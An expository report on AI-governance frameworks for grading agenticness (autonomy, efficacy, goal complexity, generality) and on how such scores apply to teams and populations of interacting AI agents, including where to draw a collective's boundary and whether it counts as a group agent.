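# Agenticness frameworks applied to collectives of AI systems

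## What agenticness frameworks grade

Agenticness is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions with little outside direction. A pocket calculator has almost none, while a program that is told to find a cheap flight to Lisbon and then searches several websites, compares the fares and buys a ticket has much more. Since 2023, researchers in AI governance (which covers rules, standards and supervision for AI systems) have proposed several frameworks for grading this property. Each splits agenticness into a few dimensions, such as autonomy or the complexity of the goals a system can handle. A system's agentic profile is the set of its separate scores on all of a framework's dimensions.

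Agenticness frameworks mostly describe one system at a time, but developers now often run AI agents in teams, where one agent hands out tasks and the others do them, or in larger populations whose agents message, trade and compete. This report calls such a set of interacting agents a collective when it is scored as a whole, and calls each agent in it a member. Whether a collective can be more agentic than any of its members depends a good deal on what the frameworks' dimensions measure, and the frameworks differ on that more than their similar vocabulary suggests.

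### Why governance uses degrees

The field has no accepted definition of an agent, though a plain label, agent or not an agent, would be easier to write into a rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which would include a thermostat. One of the newer ones requires a language model that plans and acts over many iterations. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two papers about agents from the same conference. The agents in one were language models in a hierarchy that made medical decisions, while those in the other were programs that learned games like hide-and-seek by trial and error. Raji and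 Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and found the definition still unsettled. The only government framework they know of that deals specifically with agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026, also acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

Using degrees avoids this problem and also suits regulators, who like to match the amount of oversight to the system. The usual precedent is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which sorts cars into six levels, from no automation to driving themselves under all conditions. Regulators can then set stricter rules for a level 4 car than for a level 1 car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such gradations regulators will hold very different agents to the same standard, which burdens harmless agents and leaves gaps in the oversight of others. Under their scheme,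 an agent with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

Even people who want to prohibit fully autonomous agents need a way to grade autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They see a better balance of risk and benefit in semi-autonomous systems, and argue that this balance depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and the role of humans.

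### The two frameworks of 2023

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how much of the way to a goal is left for the system to work out.
- Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world without a human in between.
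- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to reach a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long stretch of time.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest. Underspecification increases because the user no longer says which papers matter, and directness increases because no human acts between steps. The system also has to plan, because what it finds early on determines where it looks later.

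This is modelled on principal-agent theory from economics. A principal (the person, organisation or system that directs or oversees an agent) delegates a task to an agent with different information and incentives, without telling the agent how to do it. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, a view they consider false for systems that learn.

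Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, define agenticness as how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments under limited direct supervision. That gives four components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law".
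- Environmental complexity covers how many domains, stakeholders and tools are involved and how long the system has to operate. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based phone menu.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention, as some self-driving cars can under certain conditions.

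The two lists overlap, but Chan and colleagues mostly grade how a system relates to its goal and to the people around it, while Shavit and colleagues mostly grade what it can get done. A chess engine is highly goal-directed by Chan and colleagues' criteria, since everything it does serves one measurable objective, but it would score low on Shavit and colleagues' measure of goal complexity because winning at chess is the only goal it can achieve.

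### Capability, risk and responsibility

Agenticness is meant to be distinct from capability. Shavit and colleagues separate it from generality and from performance on a given task, though they allow that gains in either may unlock a system's ability to act as an agent. One of their components, goal complexity, still overlaps somewhat with capability, because it counts the range of goals a system can achieve and can include target levels of reliability and speed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two more cleanly. An agent that does well on every benchmark but must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while one that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) similarly criticizes benchmarks of completed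 tasks for conflating intelligence and agency.

Risk is harder to separate from agenticness. Chan and colleagues deny agency to many factory robots that run for long periods without an operator, because the robots affect only the product they are making inside the factory. Such a robot can still injure someone. Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness doesn't depend on having a body. On their definition, many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots, and the physical consequences of a driverless car change the stakes of its agenticness rather than how agentic it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead include the stakes in one of their scores. Readers therefore need to know which framework produced a high score before drawing any conclusion about danger.

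Agents with slightly different scores can also pose almost the same risk. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money on its own and another that fails unless a user gives a simple approval. The second agent is one level lower on their scale, but anyone willing to click "yes" gets the same result.

The 2023 frameworks agree on moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues write that calling a system agentic does not shift any responsibility from humans to the system, and compare this to an employer's liability for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They also distinguish agenticness from consciousness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, similarly uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent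 will.

Some critics regard AI agency as a myth that hides the people behind AI systems, including the badly paid workers who label their data. Chan and colleagues agree that this labour is hidden, but argue that people who rule out AI agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to a system.

### Four dimensions with levels

Neither 2023 framework has numbered levels. Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Gabriel of Google DeepMind defined levels for four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Three of these have a simple scale from 0 to 5.

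| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees everything else | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, with no transfer even to close neighbours |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
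| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call for different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human cognitive tasks |
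| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without bound and interprets underspecified objectives | Does every human cognitive task |

The autonomy column adapts the levels of driving automation used for cars. The principal is usually a human or a group of humans, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it may also be another AI system. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and limited in what it can do, because the principal loses control at that level.

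They compare pursuing a goal to solving a maze. A goal becomes more complex with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things that have to happen in parallel. It also becomes more complex if it has to satisfy several criteria at once or meet constraints such as "achieve X without letting Y happen". As a rough measure, they suggest the length of the plans a system can carry out, compared with what humans need for the same tasks. Their footnotes also tie the levels to classes from computational complexity theory, matching GC.1 to problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time and GC.5 to undecidable problems. This looks doubtful, because those classes describe whole families of problems, for example by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size, and a single goal has no place on that scale.

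Goal complexity and generality often increase together, but they don't have to. A system that managed air traffic worldwide would have very complex goals in a single domain, while a household assistant might do simple tasks in many domains.

Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from a matrix of causal impact and type of environment. Causal impact has four levels: observation only; constrained impact, which is typically local and temporary; intermediate impact, which is substantial and lasting; and comprehensive impact, which approaches full control. There are three types of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through humans who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical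 environment, the agent acts on tangible things directly, and the results may be irreversible.

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except in the column for agents that only observe, each E score in the matrix equals the degree of impact, numbered 1 to 3, plus the environment, numbered 0 to 2. One step up in impact therefore raises E as much as one step up in environment, and a constrained robot in the physical world gets the same E.3 as an agent with full control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics, say that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible further inputs.

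They also sketch a way to measure the degree of impact using empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, an observer sits near 0, a constrained agent below 0.33, an intermediate agent between 0.33 and 0.67, and a comprehensive agent above 0.67. Empowerment is normally measured in bits, though, so someone would still have to decide what counts as 1.

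The larger problem, at least for today's agents, is that some fit none of the three environments. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software interface is not "mediated" by the definition, because it does not need a human to carry out its decision, and it does not handle tangible objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them for millions of dollars, and it is not obvious which environment the second one belongs in. Most collectives of AI agents consist of software acting on software, so this gap matters a lot for them.

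The levels above follow the wording of the April 2025 preprint. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. It keeps the four dimensions, the ranges of levels and the four example systems, according to *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng. The report describes medium control of a physical environment as comparable to high control of a simulated one, but the preprint's matrix rates the former E.4 and the latter E.3 at most. Either the cells changed before publication or the reporter simplified them. According to the report, the framework is still conceptual and has no operational measurements.

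### Reading a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two language models, and the self-driving car from Waymo.

| Dimension | Waymo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.2 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 | G.1 |

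The Waymo car gets A.4 rather than A.5 because it drives itself in traffic, but people monitor it remotely and it may request their help in unusual situations. It acts directly on the physical world, where a collision cannot be undone, and its impact is limited to transport, so the matrix gives E.4. It gets GC.4 because bringing the passenger safely to the destination requires planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules while trading off safety, speed and comfort as conditions change. Its generality is only G.2 because everything it does is part of driving.

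The profile gives a regulator more information than an average would. High autonomy and high efficacy call for live monitoring and an accountable operator, because errors can accumulate before anyone understands the first alarm. Low generality means the transport authority can probably handle the matter without help from medical or education regulators.

The scores do not put the four systems in a single order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5, because it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on three. Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't be ranked this way, because Waymo scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how to weigh generality against efficacy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify how. The same problem arises when comparing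 a collective with its members. "More agentic" has a clear meaning only when one system scores at least as high on every dimension, or when the claim is about a single dimension.

The two language models in the table, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2022 and 2024, so their scores are a weak guide to how current models would score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expected profiles to go out of date, both because new models appear and because tools, memory or a new deployment can change a system's profile even when its underlying model stays the same.

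### User roles, a spectrum and a proposal to regulate

Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy, using five levels defined by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and feedback. At L4 the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer who has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

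"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's decision and proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would let the agent try a set of tasks alone, then add user involvement step by step until its success rate passes a threshold. This test is in some tension with the paper's definition of autonomy, which excludes capability, because a more capable agent needs less help to pass.

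Bent counts a system as an agent only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps a representation of the state of things between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements. Bent grades systems that do as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Of these, Bent presents only temporal coherence, the ability to keep a consistent memory and state over time, as new. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at the threshold level for interaction and goals but intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores a map of the home and its cleaning history.

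Boddy and Joseph propose regulating agency itself. They divide it into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking) and goal persistence (whether it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail). They would measure these properties with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. They would then adjust the activations to increase or decrease each property. Regulators could use the measurements to set limits for particular sectors and a hard ceiling across all of them, and insurers could use them to set premiums. They have not yet tested the proposal with experiments.

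### Which dimensions correspond

The table below compares the five frameworks that have several dimensions. It omits Feng and colleagues' scale, which would add one entry to the first row.

| What the dimension grades | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without someone stepping in | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | Independent operation |
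| Size and stakes of the effects | None | None | Efficacy | Partly environmental interaction | None |
| Working out the means | Underspecification | Partly adaptability | Only at GC.5 | Partly environmental interaction | Partly independent operation |
| Difficulty and structure of goals | None; goal-directedness asks only whether there is an objective | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour | None |
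| Breadth of tasks | None | Parts of goal and environmental complexity | Generality | None of its own | None |
| Long spans of time | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Part of goal complexity | Temporal coherence | Partly goal persistence |
| Coping with the new | None | Adaptability | Part of goal complexity | Learning and adaptation | Partly goal persistence |
| Stable preferences | None | None | None | None | Preference rigidity |

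The first row is the only one in which every entry is a whole dimension rather than a partial match, and even those entries differ slightly. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy in the usual sense corresponds most closely to directness of impact but also overlaps with their other three characteristics. Bent counts recovery from errors as part of autonomy. Directness and efficacy both concern effects on the world, but directness is about whether a human stands in between, while efficacy is about how much changes and how much that matters. A thermostat, for example, is direct but has hardly any efficacy. The two dimensions called goal complexity also differ, because Shavit and colleagues include the range of goals, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put most of that under generality.

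### What the frameworks say about several agents

Chan and colleagues define their characteristics for "the algorithmic system" and place few limits on what it can contain. One of their examples of rising agency is AutoGPT, a program that chains any number of calls to GPT-4 to finish one high-level task. They treat the chain as a single system.

In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues discuss multiple agents mainly as a matter of safe practice. A second AI system may monitor the first, and if an agent starts sub-agents, the original user should be able to stop all of them. They also warn that many systems with similar training may fail at the same time or in the same way. This is a hazard of the population of systems, and no component of agenticness measures it.

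Feng and colleagues go furthest in building other agents into the scale, because they allow a user to be an AI. If a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent to answer a person's question, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. They also suggest that a system with a mixture of levels, or with many L2 agents, is more likely to be useful than one made up entirely of L1 or L5 agents. In an all-L1 system, every agent waits for an operator to hand out the work. In an all-L5 system, the agents may communicate so little that people find the system hard to steer, debug or audit. But the certificates go to individual agents, and the combined system gets no level of its own.

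Bent comes close to scoring a collective with Smallville, a simulated village whose inhabitants are language-model characters that talk, remember and make plans together. Bent gives the inhabitants one shared profile, which rates their autonomy, for example, as intermediate to advanced. Their coordination counts as evidence for the profile, but the profile describes what an individual inhabitant can do, so it seems to apply to a typical villager rather than the village. Boddy and Joseph's sliders work on the activations inside one model, so they can't be applied to a team of separate models, which has no shared set of activations.

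Singapore's framework, as Raji and Bashir quote it, describes agentic AI as systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents". That wording fits a team of agents at least as well as a single agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion among agents as governance problems, but all four of their profiles describe single systems. They also ask when an agent becomes a different agent and when it needs a new profile, but they have in mind changes to one system, such as added tools or memory. The same question applies to a team that gains or loses a member, and anyone scoring a team first has to settle which systems belong to it.

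## Deciding which AI systems make up the collective

A collective's scores can depend on which AI systems the scorer counts as members. For example, one agent might read a company's invoices and a second might pay whatever the first one passes on. The first agent alone moves no money, but together they pay invoices with no human in between. The scorer also has to decide whether the agents' tools, any memory they share and the people who supervise them belong to the collective. How hard it is to decide what belongs depends mostly on who, if anyone, put the agents together.

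### An orchestrated team sold as one product

Many agent products contain an orchestrator, a member that divides a task, assigns the parts to other members and combines the results. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research team of agents with this structure that does engineering jobs such as finding faults in recordings from inside a vehicle. The orchestrator starts two subagents and writes a task into each one's context (everything the model receives in one call). Each subagent has its own context, its own calls to a model and its own harness (the software that feeds the model information and carries out its decisions). Each sends only its final message back to the orchestrator, and the subagents never communicate with each other. This team has three members, and anyone can check its make-up in the configuration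 files, which give each subagent a role and a set of software skills.

Tools are harder to place. Hildenbrand and colleagues count them as part of the agent because the harness supplies them. In *Agentic AI*, Darous (2026), an engineer at the French data protection authority, instead describes the available tools as the environment that the agent acts on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel follow the first approach in practice, since they scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with its tools. A reasonable compromise is to put the permission to use a tool inside the boundary and whatever the tool acts on outside it. A function that sends bank transfers is then part of the team, but the bank is not. Memory can follow a similar rule. A file belongs inside if only the team writes to it and its members use it to track the job, while a public web page that they read belongs outside.

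Supervising humans should stay outside the collective, at least for the autonomy score. If the scorer counts them as part of the system, there is no oversight left to measure, and a company whose staff approve every payment scores as fully autonomous. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, do count humans and organisations as agents, which makes sense for studying systemic risk because human reactions can be part of how a crisis spreads.

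Some sets of agents are not collectives under this rule. Darous mentions users who call each agent by hand and carry the results from one to the next. With the user outside the boundary, the agents never interact, so they are several tools that belong to one person.

### Agents of several firms

Shared protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, let agents from different companies work together. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila AI institute in Quebec, separates these interactions from orchestration within one company, because nobody can see the whole of an interaction that spans several companies. A user may see one interface and not know that the agent behind it has passed questions to specialist agents at other companies.

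When one firm's travel agent program books a room from a hotel chain's sales agent, a scorer could judge what the traveller has delegated by drawing the boundary around the travel program and treating the sales agent as part of its environment. A boundary around both agents would suit a scorer who wants to know whether a human still checks the deal. To find out whether room prices across a city are drifting upwards, the scorer would need to include every agent in the market. Darius and colleagues examine a similar case, an electricity grid in which trading agents may imitate one another or collude without explicit agreement. Such patterns arise from the agents' interaction, and nobody can deduce them from a single agent's behaviour.

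Each firm's tools and private memory belong with that firm's agent. The humans are harder to place, because each agent has its own principal and no principal oversees the whole collective.

The law doesn't provide a ready-made way to decide which systems belong to a collective either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately. The model provider, the system provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) can each have separate duties. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that this division stops working when a deployer takes a freely downloadable model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database, because the deployer has fundamentally changed what the system can do. In any case, the division is based on who supplied each layer of an agent, which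 is a poor guide to which agents act together.

### A population nobody planned

Nugteren's example of an unplanned population is the automated trading programs involved in the Flash Crash of 2010. A single sell order set off a chain of reactions among them that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual program malfunctioned.

Nobody had a list of the member programs beforehand. A scorer would have to choose a time period and draw the boundary by interaction, including each program whose trades changed what the others did next. The boundary will be blurry, because some programs react strongly to the others and some hardly at all. The programs' permission to place orders falls inside the boundary. The market's list of open orders works a little like a shared memory, since every program reads and changes it, but human traders also write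 to it, so by the rule above it belongs to the environment. Each program has its own supervisor, and an exchange that can halt trading comes closest to being a principal for the whole population.

A scorer can give such a population a profile without claiming that it is an agent, which would require separate tests of group agency.

### Copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't settle whether a profile describes one copy or all of them. They justify ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy score by what its responses can do to human thinking and decisions, without counting users, and they describe Waymo as a single car rather than a fleet. But they also write that putting agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to dramatic spikes in efficacy. That only makes sense if the profile describes the whole service, because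 adding users to the service doesn't give any individual copy more power.

Interaction also seems the better test of whether copies of one model form a collective. A thousand copies that each serve a different customer and exchange nothing are separate systems of the same type. They may all fail in the same way, but they don't work together. Copies that pass results to one another are members of a collective, even if their models are identical, because each has its own context and perhaps its own tools. For unconnected copies, a regulator could record the combined effect by listing the number of copies next to the profile of one.

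### When members join, leave or change

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open when one agent becomes a different agent, but they recommend regular reappraisal of each deployment. For a team, a liability claim may depend on whether it is still the same team, but oversight depends mainly on whether its old scores still hold. The answers can differ. If a developer gives the orchestrator a newer model, the product may keep its name and all its roles while its goal complexity goes up. Replacing a subagent with an identical copy changes the membership but none of the scores.

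Some orchestrators start and stop subagents as they need them, so the membership may change many times an hour. A scorer could score the largest and best-equipped team that the orchestrator has permission to create, rather than every version, and rescore when the permissions or the models change. This would overstate what the team usually does, but the score wouldn't go out of date with each new subagent.

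The EU's AI Act has a related concept, "substantial modification", which covers changes that affect compliance and were not foreseen in the initial assessment. Nugteren objects that this concept assumes changes happen as distinct events, while agents may adapt continuously through memory or during long tasks. Osmond and Jego think regulators worry too much about such learning. The model inside a deployed agent is usually frozen, and its "memory" is stored text that software puts back into the model's input. They warn that a duty to recertify agents that "learn" could apply when nothing in the system has changed. They are right about the model, but a profile covers the whole system, including its stored text, and a new note in a shared file can change what every member does next.

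When a collective includes systems from different companies, one company's update can change the scores of the whole collective without the others knowing. Nugteren proposes giving agents verifiable identifiers and keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct who took part in an interaction. This would at least make it possible to list the collective's members, though only after the interaction.

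### Definitions that require several agents

Some European bodies reserve the word "agentic" for collectives. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes AI agents as single systems and adds that "agentic AI goes further by coordinating multiple agents" (quoted in Darous). A 2025 European Commission report, quoted by Osmond and Jego, defines agentic AI as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". The French research institute Inria (2026) cites academics who draw the same contrast between agentic AI and AI agents. If these definitions were right, every collective that met them would be more agentic than its members simply because of how people use the word.

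Other official texts are looser. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents and that the relation between the two terms is still evolving. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Darous quotes its description of an agentic system as "one or more agents", which lets a single agent qualify. Darous nevertheless concludes that institutions generally seem to agree on the multi-agent meaning, though agentic properties appear to come from the ability to act on the environment.

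Osmond and Jego turn that last point into an objection to definitions that count models. In their view, a system is agentic because it has tools and runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. One model in such a loop, with permission to change a live database, is highly agentic. Several models that only exchange messages, with no tools and no loop, may have very little effect on the world. Such a definition would therefore exclude the dangerous single agent and include the harmless group.

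This seems right about the number of agents. But Osmond and Jego also deny that autonomy comes in degrees, because they think a system either has the loop or doesn't. Their own examples count against this, since they call one system "highly agentic" and say another has "very limited" agency. Permissions also vary widely among systems that all have the loop. Their account also still needs a boundary around the system. In the invoice example, one agent has permission to read the mail and the other has permission to pay, and the loop that matters runs through both.

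### Splitting a system to lower its scores

Where the boundary runs matters most when legal duties depend on the scores. Nugteren reports a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues under which any system with a high degree of autonomy would automatically count as high-risk. Other rules could set a threshold for goal complexity. Such rules are open to this argument:

1. The duties depend on each system's own score.
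2. The developer decides how many separately scored systems make up a product.
3. The developer can divide the work so that every part scores below the threshold, while the parts together still do what the undivided system did.
4. Nobody scores the parts together.
5. The developer can therefore escape the duties without making the product less agentic.

A purchasing system might score GC.4 if it forecasts demand, collects quotes, compares them and places orders, balancing cost against the risk of running out. If each job went to a separate agent and an ordinary program passed the results along in a fixed order, each agent would pursue one goal fairly directly, which is GC.1.

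The third premise is the most doubtful. If the work needs an orchestrator that can plan and rebalance, the orchestrator will probably reach the threshold by itself. A fixed sequence avoids this but handles unexpected situations less well, so the divided product may actually be less agentic. Some scores also stay the same after splitting, because the agent that places the orders still affects the world just as directly. Splitting can reduce quality too. Hildenbrand and colleagues point out that agents hand over work as text, which can cause misunderstandings and omissions, and that early errors can spread. They prefer a single agent wherever it does the job equally well.

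These replies narrow the argument, but plenty of routine office work fits a fixed sequence. Some evidence also suggests that separate assessments can miss what a combination does. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% when the models worked separately. The experiment measured misuse, not agenticness, but testing each model alone would have underestimated what the pair could do.

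The European Commission rejects the fourth premise. Its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, published in May 2026, treat "the combined configuration" as "a single AI system", as quoted by the AI governance company Enzai. They treat agentic systems the same way when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Enzai writes that this closes a workaround some enterprises had been building toward. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the test is whether the systems have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about an individual. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes a limited exception for genuinely separable parts that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. The draft is not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the final version is scheduled for the end of 2026.

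The AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose rather than agenticness, but the same remedy would work for agentic profiles. Assessors would score the whole configuration whenever somebody has assembled it for a purpose. Nugteren welcomes the rule but notes that it does not cover separately controlled agents that together create a risk without serving a common high-risk purpose.

### The cost of scoring every population

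Requiring a profile for every set of agents that interact would be an impractical way to close that gap, because there are too many sets. Twenty agents that can all contact one another form 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more, and open protocols connect far more than twenty. Nugteren concedes that no provider can test its agent against every possible partner, and many groups would dissolve before anyone finished scoring them. Even a single team takes time to analyse. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs of failed tasks, and marked 15–30% of the cases as uncertain.

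Nugteren replies that providers can test kinds of interaction instead of every partner. They could check how an agent behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, or alongside systems that pursue other objectives. Model providers would document what they know about interactions and what they haven't tested, while system providers and deployers would test in the settings they can observe. Nugteren also argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as multi-agent deployment becomes standard.

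Tests like these are affordable, but they show how one agent behaves around others and don't provide a profile of the population. Someone who can observe the whole population would have to produce that. For a product, the developer can do it, and for a market, the best candidate is probably the exchange or platform through which the agents deal. A population without such an operator may get a profile only after something has gone wrong.

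## When a collective can be treated as one agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer agentic profiles for any "AI agent or proto-agent", so a collective can have a profile without being an agent. They also don't require human-like mental states. In their view, a robot can cross a room and perform complicated tasks there without beliefs that resemble a person's. The same should hold for a team of robots.

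Goal complexity is harder to rate for a collective than autonomy or efficacy. A market of trading programs can move prices for hours without human intervention, so a scorer can rate its autonomy and efficacy by observing it. To rate its goal complexity, the scorer has to decide whose goal to consider. An orchestrated team has the task its principal set. Each trading program also has a goal, but the market as a whole may have none, in which case it scores GC.0 however complex the programs' own goals are.

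### Summary, system or agent

Someone who says that a team "scores A.4" for autonomy could mean any of the following:

- The score summarises the members, for example because most of them are at A.4.
- The score describes the team as a system. In certain circumstances the team does all its work alone, whatever each member could do by itself.
- The team is an agent with goals of its own, and A.4 is that agent's autonomy.

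Summarizing a team of AI systems requires only the members' scores and a rule for combining them. Describing the team as a system requires observing it at work. Calling it an agent also requires evidence that it pursues a goal as a unit and would act differently if its circumstances changed. Most oversight rules require only the system description. If a team pays invoices without human involvement, for example, a duty to monitor it makes sense whether or not the team has goals of its own.

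In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List draws a related distinction between aggregate, common and corporate beliefs and desires. An aggregate attitude is an observer's summary of the members' attitudes under some rule, such as majority or average, and a different rule can give a different answer. A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on. Common attitudes concern what members think of one another and don't describe the system as a whole. They help members coordinate, but members can coordinate well in this way without making up one agent. A corporate attitude belongs to the group itself, so attributing one to a group implies that the group is an agent.

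A market can seem to have a belief without being an agent. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, people trade bets that pay $1 if a given candidate wins. A price of 60 cents suggests that the market gives the candidate a 60% chance. Prices can also be consistent with one another, because traders profit from any inconsistency until it disappears. List treats this consistency as a by-product of the traders' incentives and classifies the market's belief as an aggregate.

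### List and Pettit's conditions

List and Philip Pettit set out an influential account of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent, whether a person, an animal, a machine or a group, must have:

- states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs
- states that motivate it towards how things should be, which play the part of desires or goals
- the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

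*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

In a team of AI agents that keeps a company's website running, a shared log of which servers are down could serve as the team's beliefs, and a stored target for loading times could serve as its goal. The members that restart servers give the team the capacity to act. For the team to be treated as one agent, the log and the target must actually guide what it does, but no single member needs to have all the information.

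On this account, a state counts as a belief because of its function, even without consciousness. List accepts that even a thermostat might count as a trivial agent. A simple system can therefore meet the conditions fairly easily, so we learn little about how agentic a team is from finding that it meets them.

The conditions still exclude many collectives. A random crowd has no organisation that could produce shared beliefs or goals. List explains a stampede as a catastrophic by-product of what individuals do, and the Flash Crash of 2010 looks similar, since the trading programs triggered one another's trades without aiming for a crash. Cooperation isn't enough either. When workers go on strike together, an example from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the individual workers remain the agents.

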